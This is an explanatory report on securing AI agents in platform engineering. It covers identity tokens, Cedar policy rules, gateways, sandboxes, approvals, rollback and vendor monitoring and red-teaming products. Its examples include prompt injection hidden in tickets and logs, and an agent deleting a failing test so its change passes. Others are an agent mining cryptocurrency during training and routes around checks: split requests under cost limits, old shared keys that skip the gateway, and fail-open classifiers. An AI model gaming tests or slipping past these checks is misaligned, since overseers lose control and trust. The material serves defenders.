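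A registry also leaves out any agent that nobody registered. A company can narrow this gap by issuing platform credentials only to registered agents, but an unregistered agent that logs in as its user would still have access.

The team can publish the platform's functions as MCP tools so that agents can use them. One tool might create a test database, with inputs for its size and how long to keep it. Gupta expects agents to use the same APIs as people, with stronger guardrails. Microsoft's *Platform Engineering for the Agentic AI era* (2026) makes the bolder claim that agents are bypassing many of the command-line tools, wrappers and web pages that used to turn a person's intention into a safe API call.

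If so, older platforms may have a problem, because some of those layers enforced the limits on what users could request. Suppose a web form offers three sizes of database but the API behind it accepts any size. An agent that calls the API directly can request a database a hundred times larger than the form allows. The platform team has to move the limit into the API before giving agents access.

VMware argues that a cost tool built into the infrastructure can control spending, while one above it can only report it, and CNCF's July post lists cost checks that run before deployment. But checking each request on its own isn't enough. Suppose a test database costs $2 an hour and the company refuses any request over $150. A database for a 48-hour weekend costs $96 and passes, so an agent that requests twenty of them separately spends $1,920 without breaking the rule. The limit has to apply to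 the running total for the agent or the task, just as a rule about outside email has to take account of which records the agent has opened.

Wondrasek (2026), in *What Platform Engineering 2.0 Changes From the 1.0 Era*, suggests giving each short-lived environment its own identity, a resource limit, a stated lifespan and automatic removal. That would cap the cost of databases that an agent creates and leaves running. A company would need a separate limit on model spending, since an agent that creates nothing on the platform still incurs charges for the text it reads and writes.

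### One agent-written change, from request to rollback

Suppose an employee at an online shop asks a coding agent to correct the tax on invoices. The agent edits the code, adds a library (ready-made code) that handles tax rates, and proposes the change. The change then goes through a typical DevSecOps pipeline.

The pipeline should record where each change came from. Version control software has long stored an author's name with the change, but anyone can type any name. A reliable record requires the agent to sign the change with its own key and the company to log the model version, the task and the person who set it. Signing is an old technique, but recording the model and the task is new. When a colleague wrote the code, a name was usually enough, because anyone with a question could ask that person. An agent's session may no longer exist when a question comes up, so the log has to contain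 the answer.

Delivery pipelines have long scanned code for secrets and unsafe dependencies. A secret scanner searches for text that resembles a password or key, and a dependency scanner compares the libraries in a change with a list of known vulnerabilities. Both work the same way whoever wrote the code, but agents add risks they don't cover. Gupta warns that a secret can end up in a log or in an agent's context window (the text the model reads), where a scan of the finished code would not find it. Language models also sometimes invent library names. If an attacker has published a malicious library under an invented name, the scanner may pass it because nobody has reported it yet, but a list of approved libraries would stop it.

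The policy check, run by an engine such as Open Policy Agent, also predates agents, but some of its rules need to be stricter for them. An agent shouldn't be able to edit the pipeline's settings, the policy files or the tests that its own change must pass, because an agent told to make the tests pass might delete a failing test. Companies have long separated duties so that the same employee can't write and approve a change. They could often be lax about this because an employee who deleted a test would have to explain it to colleagues.

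Then the company has to decide whether a person must review the change. Many companies already accept routine library updates from a script without anyone reading them. But an agent, unlike these scripts, can make any kind of change, so the company has to sort changes by risk. It might let the agent correct a spelling mistake on a help page by itself but require an accountant and a developer to check any change to the tax calculation.

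Gupta expects companies to keep a person in the loop where they lack confidence in an agent and to remove the person as confidence builds. This is sensible only if the confidence comes from the same kind of work. A hundred good edits to help pages are little reason to trust the agent with tax, and a company should become less confident again when its supplier replaces the model. Companies will be under pressure to remove people sooner than that. In RedMonk's *Platform Engineering 2.0* (2026), a Broadcom-sponsored interview, Gupta says organisations that made four releases a year can now make forty. If the number of reviewers stays the same, each release gets about a tenth of the attention, or most releases go unreviewed.

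An agent could do some of the reviewing, but if it uses the same model as the agent that wrote the code, it may well make the same mistake about tax.

Once the change passes, the pipeline releases it in stages. One per cent of customers might get the new calculation, then ten per cent, then everyone, as long as nothing goes wrong. Staged release and rollback, which restores the previous version, are old techniques that suit agent-written code because they can work even if nobody has understood it. However, they only help if the pipeline measures the right thing. The shop's software could charge the wrong tax without producing an error message, so the pipeline would have to compare the new invoices with independently calculated amounts. If the amounts differed, rollback would restore the old code, but the shop would still have to correct the invoices it had already sent.

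Companies can already set a rollback to start automatically when errors pass a fixed threshold. CNCF forecasts that an agent will also work out the cause and choose the remedy. That would be new and riskier, because a wrong diagnosis could lead the agent to change something that was working.

### What the teams do now

Mark Khuzam, a senior engineer at Netflix, gives the most concrete account of how the work is changing. The abstract of his QCon San Francisco talk, *Platform Engineering for Agents* (2026), describes the year his team spent reworking the code behind Netflix's sign-up and billing pages. Khuzam observes that agents work well when there is one standard way to do something but drift when there are five. Human developers worked slowly enough to cope with the variety. The team began by choosing the standard patterns. Khuzam also sees agents as the first tool fast enough to do the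 tidying that people never had time for. This is one team's experience, and the abstract gives no figures for how much the agents improved.

Daniels, in *Engineering Beyond Agile*, says the platform engineer's job is moving from helping developers go faster to shaping how they work. Platform engineers increasingly decide which choices the whole organisation should standardise and write the code that implements those standards. Atulpriya Sharma, who helps run CNCF's platform engineering community group, goes further in CNCF's July post, calling the platform "the centralised governance layer for the enterprise".

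Platform teams are infrastructure specialists who can judge whether a database is too large, but they probably don't know which refunds are fair or which supplier contracts are confidential. For the platform to enforce rules about such things, people elsewhere in the company have to write the rules and keep them current. Otherwise the platform team will enforce what it understands, such as permissions and budgets, and leave the rest to the model's judgement.

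CNCF's January forecast predicts that platform engineers will check the quality of golden paths that AI generates and improves. Site reliability engineers, who keep live systems running, would set the limits for automated repairs and handle complex or unfamiliar failures themselves. But engineers learn to handle unusual failures partly by handling ordinary ones. If agents take over the ordinary ones, the engineers may be out of practice when they are needed most.

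### Whether "2.0" is new

Much evidence supports the sceptical view that "2.0" is a new name for existing practice. The version numbers don't mean much, since the infrastructure software company env zero had published *Platform Engineering 3.0* (2025) the year before. In the RedMonk interview, Gupta describes Broadcom's part in the project as "shaping the narrative" about where platform engineering goes next. In the Techstrong TV interview, he says the principles of role-based access and minimum privilege will be "exactly the same" for agents, only applied more strongly.

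Gupta's main example also supports the sceptics' case. The article for Platform Engineering opens with an experimental agent from research teams linked to Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during training. A cloud firewall flagged the activity, and Gupta takes this as an argument for "2.0" because the control was in the infrastructure. But firewalls are much older than agents, and this one flagged the mining without an agent registry or a check on each tool call.

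Wondrasek, writing for a software services firm, considers a vendor's "2.0" real if it has replaced templates designed for people with interfaces that software can read and call. This test is easy to apply but too lenient. Microsoft says platform engineering has relied on APIs for a decade, so a well-built older platform might come close to passing without any controls designed for agents.

Wondrasek and Gupta both warn that golden paths can become "golden cages", and they favour parts that teams can combine more freely. This is in some tension with the experience of Khuzam's team, which found that agents need fewer ways to do things. A platform could satisfy both by giving agents an interface they can read and only a few approved combinations of parts, but that would be very close to a golden path without the web form.

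A more demanding test would check whether the platform refuses a request that an older one would have granted. The tester could give an agent valid credentials and a permitted tool, then have it read a document that contains hidden instructions. If the platform treats the agent's next call exactly as it would have before, it is doing ordinary access control. If it narrows the agent's permissions or holds a sensitive call for a person to check, it is authorising actions in the way Gupta describes.

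Passing that test in one demonstration would not show whether the change matters in daily use. To show that, companies would have to publish how many calls their platforms refused, how many of those refusals were mistakes, and how many harmful calls got through.

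## How one agent action is identified, authorised, contained and undone

To refuse a harmful call, a platform has to establish who sent it and which rules apply, and make sure the agent can't do the same thing another way. Suppose a developer on an online shop's payments team asks an agent to find out why the team's test environment keeps crashing. The agent reads the logs, concludes that a storage volume (a virtual disk) is corrupted, and sends a request to delete it so that the platform can create a clean one. This is a sensible repair if the agent is right, but if it has picked the wrong volume, the shop may lose data that nobody can recreate.

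Most of the documentation on the controls that apply to this request comes from open-source projects or from AWS, Microsoft and Google, which sell cloud services.

### Who is asking

The simplest way to let the agent delete volumes is to give it a key that the storage service accepts. HKU SPACE's *Govern AI agent tool access with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, a repost of an AWS article, describes a hypothetical engineer who opens a colleague's laptop and finds the password for a live database in plain text in an agent's settings file, beside a reminder to change it. A shared key works for anyone who copies it, usually until somebody replaces it. The storage service's log can show which key the caller used, but not which agent or person the caller was.

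The alternative is to give each agent its own identity and a short-lived token, which often expires after about an hour. The token is a signed statement from the company's login system about who the agent is and what it may do.

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, the part of Microsoft's login service that covers agents, uses blueprints, each of which describes one kind of agent and holds its credentials. According to Microsoft, each agent made from a blueprint has an identity with permissions but no credentials of its own. When an agent calls a tool in Foundry, Microsoft's service for running agents, the hosting software presents the blueprint's credentials and receives a token for that agent. Microsoft says developers never handle the tokens themselves, so fewer tokens are left in settings files.

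The token can represent the agent alone or the agent acting for a person. If it represents the agent alone, the shop has to record elsewhere that the developer set the task. If the agent acts for the developer, the login system uses what Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* calls an on-behalf-of exchange. The developer signs in to an ordinary application, which passes the developer's token to the agent's software. That software exchanges it for a token that the storage tool accepts. The exchange works only if the developer has consented and the agent has the necessary permission.

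Delegation helps with the confused deputy, an old security problem that Tallam expects agents to reproduce at scale. The problem arises when a program with broad authority acts on a request from someone with less, and does something that person could not have done directly. For example, an employee who is not allowed to delete volumes could ask the repair agent to do it. With a delegated token, the storage service can check the employee's permissions as well as the agent's.

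But delegation doesn't make the agent's access narrow. If the developer is allowed to delete live volumes, a token with all the developer's permissions lets the agent delete them too, even when it is only fixing a test fault. The token should cover only the test environment and the operations the repair needs. A speaker in Akamai's *AI Agents in Kubernetes* compares giving an agent access to giving an intern access to a company's systems. The comparison works for permissions, but an agent acts much faster than an intern. A token that expires after an hour is useless to a thief who finds it next week, but it still gives an agent enough time to delete a volume, which takes only a second or so.

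Blueprints also concentrate risk. Compass Security (2026), reviewing the Entra design, warns that an attacker who obtains a blueprint's credentials may affect every agent identity made from it. Microsoft says that permissions granted to a blueprint also pass to its agents. The shop would therefore be safer using separate blueprints for agents on test systems and agents on live ones.

SPIFFE, an open standard common on Kubernetes, is used to identify running programs in general. The SPIFFE software checks where and how a program is running, then gives it a short-lived certificate or token, so nobody has to put a password in the program's files. This identifies the program but not the employee it is acting for, so the company has to pass on the employee's delegation separately.

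AWS announced its own version, IAM for Agents, on 1 December 2026. Each agent, and each helper an agent starts, is to have its own credentials and no more access than the person it works for. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* notes that AWS had not yet explained how these identities relate to the roles its customers already use. Whatever its identity is called, an agent that runs under a broad role can still do everything the role allows.

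### Whether the call may go ahead

With a token, the repair agent can call tools through a gateway. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, a policy engine checks each call that goes through the gateway. The policy feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that a company should treat the model as an untrusted actor. Prompt injection or a mistake can defeat both written instructions and alignment training, so the company can't rely on either to enforce limits on what the model does. Alignment is still needed, because the model chooses among the calls that the rules allow.

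The agent first asks the gateway which tools are available. The gateway leaves out any tool that the rules would never allow it to use, so an agent that may never delete volumes doesn't receive a description of the deletion tool. In this case the deletion tool is on the list, and the model writes a call to it with the volume's identifier and the environment, "test". AWS checks the token before evaluating any policy and rejects anonymous callers, according to its *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

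The policy engine then needs a rule. AWS developed the policy language Cedar, which is open source, for this kind of decision. A rule for the shop might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"TestStorage___delete_volume",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:123456789012:gateway/test-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("agent") &&
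  principal.getTag("agent") == "test-repair" &&
  principal.hasTag("team") &&
  principal.getTag("team") == "payments" &&
  context.input.environment == "test"
};
```

`permit` means the engine may allow the call if everything after it is true. The `principal` is the caller, which must have a login token. The `action` is the tool, here `delete_volume` in a group the shop has named `TestStorage`. The `resource` is the gateway that receives the call, identified by its full AWS name. The volume itself appears only among the call's arguments.

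In the conditions after `when`, the tags come from the token, so the shop's login system has to include the agent's name and the developer's team in it. AWS shows how to add an employee's department to a token in this way. Everything under `context.input` comes from the arguments the model wrote.

According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the engine refuses the call if any `forbid` rule matches. Otherwise, it allows the call only if at least one `permit` rule matches. The order of the rules makes no difference. If the shop later forbids all deletions during a product launch, the new rule will override the existing `permit` rule without anyone having to edit the old one.

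The rule's weakness is its last condition, because the model supplies the word "test" itself, even though it can't change the tags. If it misidentifies a live volume as a test volume, it will write "test" beside the wrong identifier and the condition will be true. The rule can't look up the volume in the shop's storage system, because AWS limits what policies can refer to.

A better safeguard is to give the `TestStorage` tool a credential that works only in the test environment. The storage service would then reject any request that used the identifier of a live volume. The rule would still control which agents and teams may use the tool, but the separation between test and live systems would no longer depend on an argument written by the model.

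### The same check inside the agent's software

Microsoft's design puts the check in a different place, inside the agent's own software. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (Microsoft, 2026) presents open-source packages that plug into the frameworks developers use to build agents. The check runs as middleware, which is code that handles each action before it takes effect. Microsoft advertises that this needs no separate proxy and adds less than a tenth of a millisecond of delay.

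In June 2026 Microsoft added the Agent Control Specification, a standard format for stating when to check an agent and what information to check. It has eight checkpoints, from the agent's start to its shutdown, including the moments before and after each model call and tool call. For the storage volume, the most important check comes just before the tool call. The agent's software passes the policy engine the arguments, the tool's security labels and a snapshot of the session, which may include the user's role, earlier calls and any approvals. The engine can allow the call, allow it with a warning, refuse it or pass it to a person. If the check itself fails, the specification requires a refusal.

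The repair agent reads logs, which can contain text from outsiders, such as a customer's name or a failed web request. Another checkpoint, after the log tool runs, could look for hidden instructions in that text before it reaches the model. The snapshot also makes it possible to apply rules that depend on an agent's earlier steps, such as the one against emailing outsiders after reading a customer record.

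However, middleware relies on the snapshot that the agent's software builds, so a rule about approvals can't work if the software leaves approvals out of the snapshot. Middleware also tends to treat a whole script as one step, the problem that Kaptein and colleagues raised. A separate gateway can check each call that a script makes to the storage service, as long as that service accepts calls only from the gateway.

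A company can use both, and Microsoft's toolkit accepts rules written in Cedar and in Open Policy Agent's language. The second check protects against a fault in the first one's software. It won't catch the mistake if the same person wrote both sets of rules with the same wrong idea of which volumes can safely be deleted.

### What the sandbox isolates

To investigate the crash, the agent probably has to run commands and short programs it has written itself, and these may never pass through the gateway. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) explains that Agent Sandbox, an open-source project within Kubernetes, was started to run such unchecked code safely.

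Sandboxes differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and the network. An ordinary container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network connections, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel. A user-space kernel such as gVisor is a program that handles most of the requests the agent's code would otherwise make to the machine's kernel. A small virtual machine, such as one created by Kata Containers, has its own kernel, and processor features isolate it from the rest of the machine. The extra isolation usually slows programs somewhat or uses more memory.

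According to Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, the project manages long-running sandboxes that keep their identity and stored data, and leaves this isolation to gVisor, Kata Containers or a similar system. A company that uses Agent Sandbox therefore still has to choose how strongly to isolate its agents. Northflank's *Agent Sandbox on Kubernetes*, from a company that sells sandbox hosting, lists pausing, resuming and scheduled deletion among the project's functions. Kata Containers describes its integration with Agent Sandbox as working but thinly documented.

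None of these types of sandbox would stop the agent from deleting the volume, because they protect the machine on which the agent runs and the other programs on it. A deletion request is ordinary network traffic to a storage service elsewhere. Even an agent in the strongest virtual machine can delete the volume if the sandbox can reach that service and contains a credential that the service accepts.

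The safest setting for outgoing traffic is to block everything except the gateway and the few other destinations that the task requires. Kubernetes' built-in network policies can do much of this, but they work with addresses and ports, so they can't distinguish a request to read a volume's status from a request to delete it. *The Container Was Always There* (suthakamal) describes a policy engine that also checks which program is sending the request, what type of request it is and which path it names. Such an engine could let the repair agent read the volume's status but not delete the volume. However, it would have to inspect the traffic, so the company would have another component to protect.

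In suthakamal's example, the agent can read its own restrictions and propose changes for a person to approve. AWS instead hides forbidden tools from the agent, which prevents anyone from persuading it to call them. But an agent that can't find a deletion tool may look for another way to fix the crash. If it can read "deletion requires approval", it can ask for approval. A visible rule is therefore probably better for a repair agent.

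The credential for the storage service should stay outside the sandbox. The gateway can add it to each approved call after the call has left the agent, so the agent cannot leak the credential into a log or copy it into a program. The agent can still misuse the credential indirectly, through calls that the rules allow.

### Getting the volume back

Suppose every check passes but the agent is wrong. The volume was healthy and held test data that the team had spent three weeks building.

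The shop would lose nothing if the agent made the change in stages. It could disconnect the volume, start the test environment with an empty one and see whether the crashes stopped. If they continued, it could reconnect the old volume. It would delete that volume only after the repair had worked.

Delayed deletion gives similar protection without depending on the agent's judgment. The storage service marks the volume as deleted and hides it, but erases it only after, say, seven days. Kubernetes has a related setting that keeps a volume's data when a user deletes the claim that gives a program access to the volume. For volumes that Kubernetes creates on request, the usual default is to delete the data too, so the platform team has to change the setting to keep it. The delay protects the shop only if the agent's credential doesn't allow the agent to shorten it.

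Backups have to be separate in the same sense. If the agent's token can also delete the backups, one mistaken clean-up could remove both the data and its backups. A copy in another account, under different credentials, would survive, but it may be out of date. If the shop backs up at two in the morning and the agent deletes the volume at four in the afternoon, the team loses fourteen hours of work. The team also needs to test restoring a backup before relying on one.

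Another option is to ask a person first. GitHub's *Agent Safety & Governance* recommends requiring human approval for actions such as deleting records. AgentCore can enforce this with a rule. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if an approval tool has returned approval within the past hour for the same stock and the same number of shares. The shop's rule would require approval for the specific volume the agent is about to delete, because a general approval to "delete the corrupted volume" would leave the agent free to choose the wrong one.

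The approval tool has to send the question to a person, and the agent must have no way of answering it. The rule in AWS's example also lets the agent reuse an approval, so it could make the same sale twice within the hour. That hardly matters for a volume, which the agent can delete only once, but a company that adapted the rule for payments would need to limit how many each approval allows.

These rules apply within a session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. A new session starts with no history, so the engine will find no approval and safely refuse the deletion. But a limit such as three deletions per session becomes unreliable because, as AWS warns, the count restarts at zero. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes separate limits that apply to each user across all sessions, but they count requests per second or per minute. They would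 slow down an agent that was deleting volumes in a loop, but they wouldn't prevent it from deleting a single wrong volume.

Frequent approvals tire reviewers and slow the agent down. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that many users feel the constant waiting defeats the purpose of automation. Delayed deletion reduces the number of approval requests. If the shop can recover any deleted test volume for a week, it may not need to require approval for those deletions, and it can save approvals for actions it can't reverse.

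Microsoft's toolkit includes a kill switch for stopping an agent that has started to do damage. But ending the agent's process doesn't recall requests it has already sent, and the agent's tokens may remain valid until they expire. The shop should therefore also disable the agent's identity and withdraw its tools at the gateway.

A sudden stop can leave a job half finished, with the old volume disconnected and no new one in its place. Microsoft's toolkit supports sagas, a technique from database design in which each step has a matching step that reverses it. A disconnected volume can be reconnected, but erasing a volume has no reversing step, so the delay and the backup matter more here than the saga.

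The toolkit also automatically restricts an agent whose safety measure drops below 99%, according to Claw Times. That may catch an agent that keeps breaking rules, but it isn't designed for a single serious mistake. An agent that made one bad deletion in 500 actions would still score 99.8%, even if the measure counted the deletion as a failure.

To reconstruct what happened, the shop needs a log of the agent, the developer who set the task, the tool, the arguments, the version of the rules, the decision and the result. GitHub recommends a log that lets software add entries but not change or delete them. The identity work described earlier helps only if the logs preserve those identities, and they don't always. Microsoft says the activity logs for Graph, its interface to services such as email and files, don't currently distinguish agents from other identities. An agent appears as an application,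 or as a user if it has a user account, so an investigator has to compare the entry with the sign-in logs to identify the agent.

### Where a model's judgement enters

Most of the checks on the deletion are deterministic, but a model can influence several of them.

| Step | Deterministic part | Part that can depend on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the action | None | Deciding that the volume is corrupted, and which volume it is |
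| Identity | Checking that the token is genuine and has not expired | None |
| Writing the rules | Checking them for contradictions | Turning a plain-language request into a rule |
| Authorisation | Comparing the call with the rules | Writing the arguments, and any risk score that a rule uses |
| Containment | Blocking network routes and withholding credentials | None |
| Recovery | Enforcing the delay and keeping the backup | Judging whether the repair worked, and explaining the request to the approver |

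AWS's *Policy authoring guide* explains that customers now write policies in Dogwood, an open-source language that accepts every valid Cedar rule and adds new kinds of condition. One kind uses a risk score from a guardrail, a classifier that looks for problems such as unsafe content or attempted prompt injection. According to Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, the guardrail returns a number from 0 to 1, and the rule compares it with a threshold.

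The comparison always gives the same result for the same score, but the score itself can be wrong. If the shop blocks calls that score above 0.8 and an attacker's text scores 0.79, the engine will correctly apply the rule and let the attack through. Guardrails are still useful because a classifier can detect things that no fixed rule can describe, but a company shouldn't count a rule that relies on a classifier's score among its guarantees.

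In its launch post, Microsoft says the toolkit addresses all ten of the main agent risks listed by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, with "deterministic" enforcement. But the toolkit handles goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do, with a "semantic intent classifier". The classifier has to estimate what a request means, and its estimate can be wrong even if it gives the same answer every time.

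The developer who approves the deletion will often rely on the agent's explanation of why the volume is corrupted. If the agent has misread the logs, its explanation will contain the same error. The approval screen should therefore also show facts directly from the storage service, such as the volume's age, its size, when a program last used it and which systems are connected to it.

### Calls that never pass the gateway

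A gateway can check only the calls it receives. If the storage service still accepts an old shared key, and the agent finds that key in a settings file, the agent can call the service directly and bypass the Cedar rule. Better rules can't prevent this, so the shop has to retire the key and set the storage service to accept calls only from the gateway. The limits on outgoing traffic provide a second barrier.

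Sometimes a call passes through the gateway unchecked. AWS's policy engine blocks every call by default, but only after a company has attached it to the gateway. Trend Micro warns in its security recommendations that without a policy engine, any agent that can log in to the gateway can use every tool behind it.

Splitting systems into separate accounts is a good way to keep test and live credentials apart, but it can create another gap. AWS's session-based rules don't control requests between a gateway and an agent runtime in a different account or region. An organisation that had separated its accounts would have to check that its approval rule still applied.

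### Rules that are consistent and wrong

Cedar's designers left out features such as loops so that software could analyse the rules mathematically. AWS uses this analysis to find mistakes before a rule takes effect. It can detect a rule that no request could satisfy, such as one that requires a customer to have both gold and platinum status. It can also detect a rule that allows everything, or a `forbid` that cancels out a `permit`.

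The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, an administrator changes an exception so that it blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products only for orders of more than 200 units. The extra condition makes the policy looser, even though it looks stricter, because an order for 73 units, which the old version refused, now qualifies for the discount. Many human reviewers would miss this, but the analysis finds it automatically.

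The analysis cannot check whether a rule matches what its author meant, though. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but the rule it gives requires the amount to be below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. The software finds no contradiction because the rule is consistent. The error is harmless here because it makes the rule too strict, but the same slip in the other direction would let through refunds that the company wanted to stop.

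A wrong tool name can also cause trouble. The refund rule on that page puts two underscores between the tool's group and its name, but AWS says elsewhere that the format needs three. In a `permit` rule, a wrong name would probably stop the tool from working and be noticed, but in a `forbid` rule it could silently leave the tool unprotected. AWS checks rules against the list of available tools, which should catch this kind of mistake.

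AWS Greenlight, which AWS released in preview on 1 December 2026, takes the mathematical approach further. Customers describe their rules in ordinary language. The service turns them into rules that software enforces, and uses automated reasoning to prove that agents will stay within them. Wheatley reports that AWS presents this as a replacement for repeated testing and a way to rely less on human approval. A proof can cover cases that no tester would think of, but it applies to the formal rule, and somebody still has to confirm that this rule matches what the company wanted. KBY Technologies makes the same point with the rule "never share customer data", which is easy to write and hard to test. For example, an agent shares customer data when it answers a customer's question about their own order.

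An easier precaution is to test a rule before enforcing it. AWS lets customers run session-based rules in a mode that only records what the engine would have decided. The shop could run its deletion rule this way for a week and check each volume the rule would have let the agent delete.

### Permitted actions that do harm

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, which is unusually frank for vendor documentation, says the toolkit can stop an agent from calling a forbidden tool. The toolkit doesn't detect whether the content sent to a permitted tool is invented, or whether an injected instruction has corrupted the agent's reasoning. It also doesn't link permitted actions that add up to an attack. These gaps are hard to reconcile with the launch post's claim that the toolkit addresses all ten OWASP risks, unless "address" means offering some control for each.

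The repair agent could do harm in this way without any attacker. Suppose it deletes the right volume, in the right environment, with a valid token and the developer's approval. The volume was corrupted, and deleting it stops the crashes. But the corruption came from a fault in the payment software, which the team is about to release to customers, and the volume was the best evidence of that fault. A backup would help only if someone looked at it, and nobody has a reason to, because the test environment now works. The rules would allow this deletion just as they would allow a good repair. A more careful agent might have asked why the volume was corrupted before asking to delete it.

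## What cloud security vendors now sell for agents

A gateway rule that checks a call against a list of permitted tools can't distinguish a useful deletion from one that destroys evidence. Security companies sell products that use other information, such as the text an agent reads, the programs it starts on a laptop and the accounts it could use. They also sell tools that attack an agent before release to find its weaknesses. Almost everything published about these products comes from their sellers. Where the marketing and the technical documentation differ, the documentation is usually more reliable, because customers who follow it will notice errors.

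### Mapping the cloud account

An online shop's marketing department might build an agent on a cloud AI service and connect it to the customer database without telling the security team. Wiz, a cloud security company that Google now owns, looks for such agents by scanning its client's cloud account. Security vendors call this kind of scan "agentless" because the client installs no extra software. Wiz lists the AI services, code libraries and development kits it finds and places them on a graph of the whole account. It later extended the graph to agents and their MCP connections.

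The graph can reveal risks that arise only from a combination of settings. The marketing agent might answer questions from the public website and also run under a role that can read every customer record. Either setting could be reasonable alone, but together they give a stranger a way to reach the records through the agent.

The scan checks settings, permissions and where sensitive data is stored. It reports dangerous combinations and missing guardrails, which someone has to fix. It can show what an agent could reach, but it doesn't allow or block individual calls.

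Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security Posture Management* describes a similar map that also covers the data a company uses to train models. For agents inside rented business software, Palo Alto Networks' *SaaS AI Agent Security* offers "automated enforcement mechanisms", although the feature is in beta with limited availability, according to a note on the same page.

Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026) compares 23 products and calls a registry without enforcement "an incomplete control system". It also warns about products that reliably block tool calls but have little information about the business rule behind them. This market review relies on public documents, so it can't show how well any of the products work.

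### Classifiers for prompts and tool results

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as malicious and harmless. Suppose a stranger sends the shop a support ticket with a hidden instruction to email a customer's order history to an outside address. A classifier could inspect the ticket before the customer service agent reads it.

Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS AI Runtime API Intercept* describes a scanning service that checks for prompt injection, unsafe output and leaks of sensitive data. The shop's application sends each prompt or model response to the service, which returns an assessment and a recommended action.

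On its marketing page, *AI Runtime Security*, Palo Alto Networks promises to "detect and block prompt injections" in real time. According to its documentation, customers have to do some of this work themselves. The company tells developers to turn on the types of detection they want and set the action to "block". The service then labels malicious content, but the customer's own software has to act on the label. If a developer forgets to send tool results for scanning, a malicious result will reach the model unchecked. The company also sells ready-made connections that need less work, including an MCP server that scans calls to outside tools.

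The shop also has to decide what happens when the scan fails. Palo Alto's results include fields for detectors that timed out or produced an error. Aembit's *CrowdStrike AIDR Content Security* explains the choice more fully. Aembit sells access control for software and can pass an agent's traffic to a classifier from CrowdStrike, another security company. CrowdStrike rejects text above a size limit. If the customer has set Aembit to "fail open", the oversized text goes through uninspected, so an attacker might get an instruction through by hiding it in a very long document. Otherwise Aembit blocks the text, and the agent can't read long documents at all.

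CrowdStrike's classifier similarly detects problems but leaves another component to enforce a block. The company's *AIDR Overview* (AIDR stands for "AI detection and response") lists three responses to a detection: report it, transform the text (for example, by masking a card number) or block it. To block, CrowdStrike sends a flag to the "collector", the component that submitted the text, and the collector determines how to enforce it. According to CrowdStrike's *Get Started with AIDR for Agents*, enforcement is automatic in browsers, MCP connections and some gateways, but an application that calls the service directly has to enforce the block itself.

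### Watching agents on laptops and servers

A coding agent on a developer's laptop may never use the shop's gateway. CrowdStrike has long sold a sensor, a program that runs on laptops and servers and records what other programs do. The company now offers two ways to add AI activity to that record, which differ in what they can stop.

CrowdStrike's *Network Inspection* describes how the sensor reads traffic between a Windows computer and AI services, including the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The sensor can log a suspicious prompt but can't block or change it. It also ignores attached files and doesn't pass on any event larger than one mebibyte, about a million characters of plain English.

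The default settings limit the analysis further. CrowdStrike's *Deploy Falcon Endpoint Collector* explains that the analysis covers only the user's input and the assistant's immediate response, leaving out tool definitions, system messages and the agent's intermediate steps. If a developer asks for a bug fix and the agent reads a malicious web page halfway through the job, the default analysis could miss the page. CrowdStrike sells a detector for malicious instructions in tool descriptions, but the endpoint product doesn't analyse those descriptions until the customer changes this setting. CrowdStrike warns that the change significantly increases data volume and cost.

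The other method can block activity. It uses hooks, points where Claude Code pauses to consult an outside program. According to CrowdStrike's *Claude Code Collector*, the hooks send that program each prompt before the model processes it, each tool call before it runs, and each result afterwards. In CrowdStrike's example, a user types a US social security number into a prompt, and Claude Code refuses to process the prompt. Blocking a tool's result doesn't stop the call, because the tool has already run.

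The hooks don't pass on the model's answers, its extended thinking (the reasoning it writes before answering) or the context of helper agents. They also depend on a settings file. CrowdStrike advises companies to use the version that ordinary users can't override, so that developers can't disable the check. This also protects the file from the agent, which can edit files.

The sensor's older functions help when these checks miss something. Techzine's *CrowdStrike Falcon update makes the endpoint the hub for AI security* reports that security staff can trace suspicious activity to the program that caused it and cut the computer off from the network. Disconnecting the computer could stop an agent from sending out more files, but it would not recover those already sent, and it would interrupt the developer's work.

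These limits may change soon. CrowdStrike lists an AI gateway and blocking for several popular agents among its latest releases.

### Managing machine accounts

CyberArk, which Palo Alto Networks bought in 2026, became known for protecting the accounts that can do the most damage, such as those of system administrators. When it announced the deal, Palo Alto Networks (2025) described agents as an "emerging class of privileged identities" that need the same protection.

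Much of that protection comes from removing standing privileges, which are access rights an account holds all the time. The shop's repair agent, for example, would receive the right to delete storage volumes for one task and lose it afterwards. An identity product reads accounts, permissions and login records, and can block an action by refusing a credential. As with short-lived tokens, the agent can still misuse access it has good reason to hold.

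Palo Alto Networks (2026) says machine identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. That count includes ordinary programs, so it is a reason to manage machine accounts in general but a poor guide to the number of agents.

### Attacking the agent before release

Several vendors now sell software that automates red teaming, which means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. RegTech Analyst's *F5 acquires CalypsoAI to boost enterprise AI security* reports that CalypsoAI's tool used more than 10,000 attack prompts a month and turned the results into risk scores. Lakera collects attacks through Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick an AI system. Check Point (2025), which bought Lakera, claims that Gandalf has supplied more than 80 million attack patterns.

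A red-teaming tool reads the agent's responses and reports which attacks worked. It doesn't block anything, but the shop could refuse to release an agent with a poor score.

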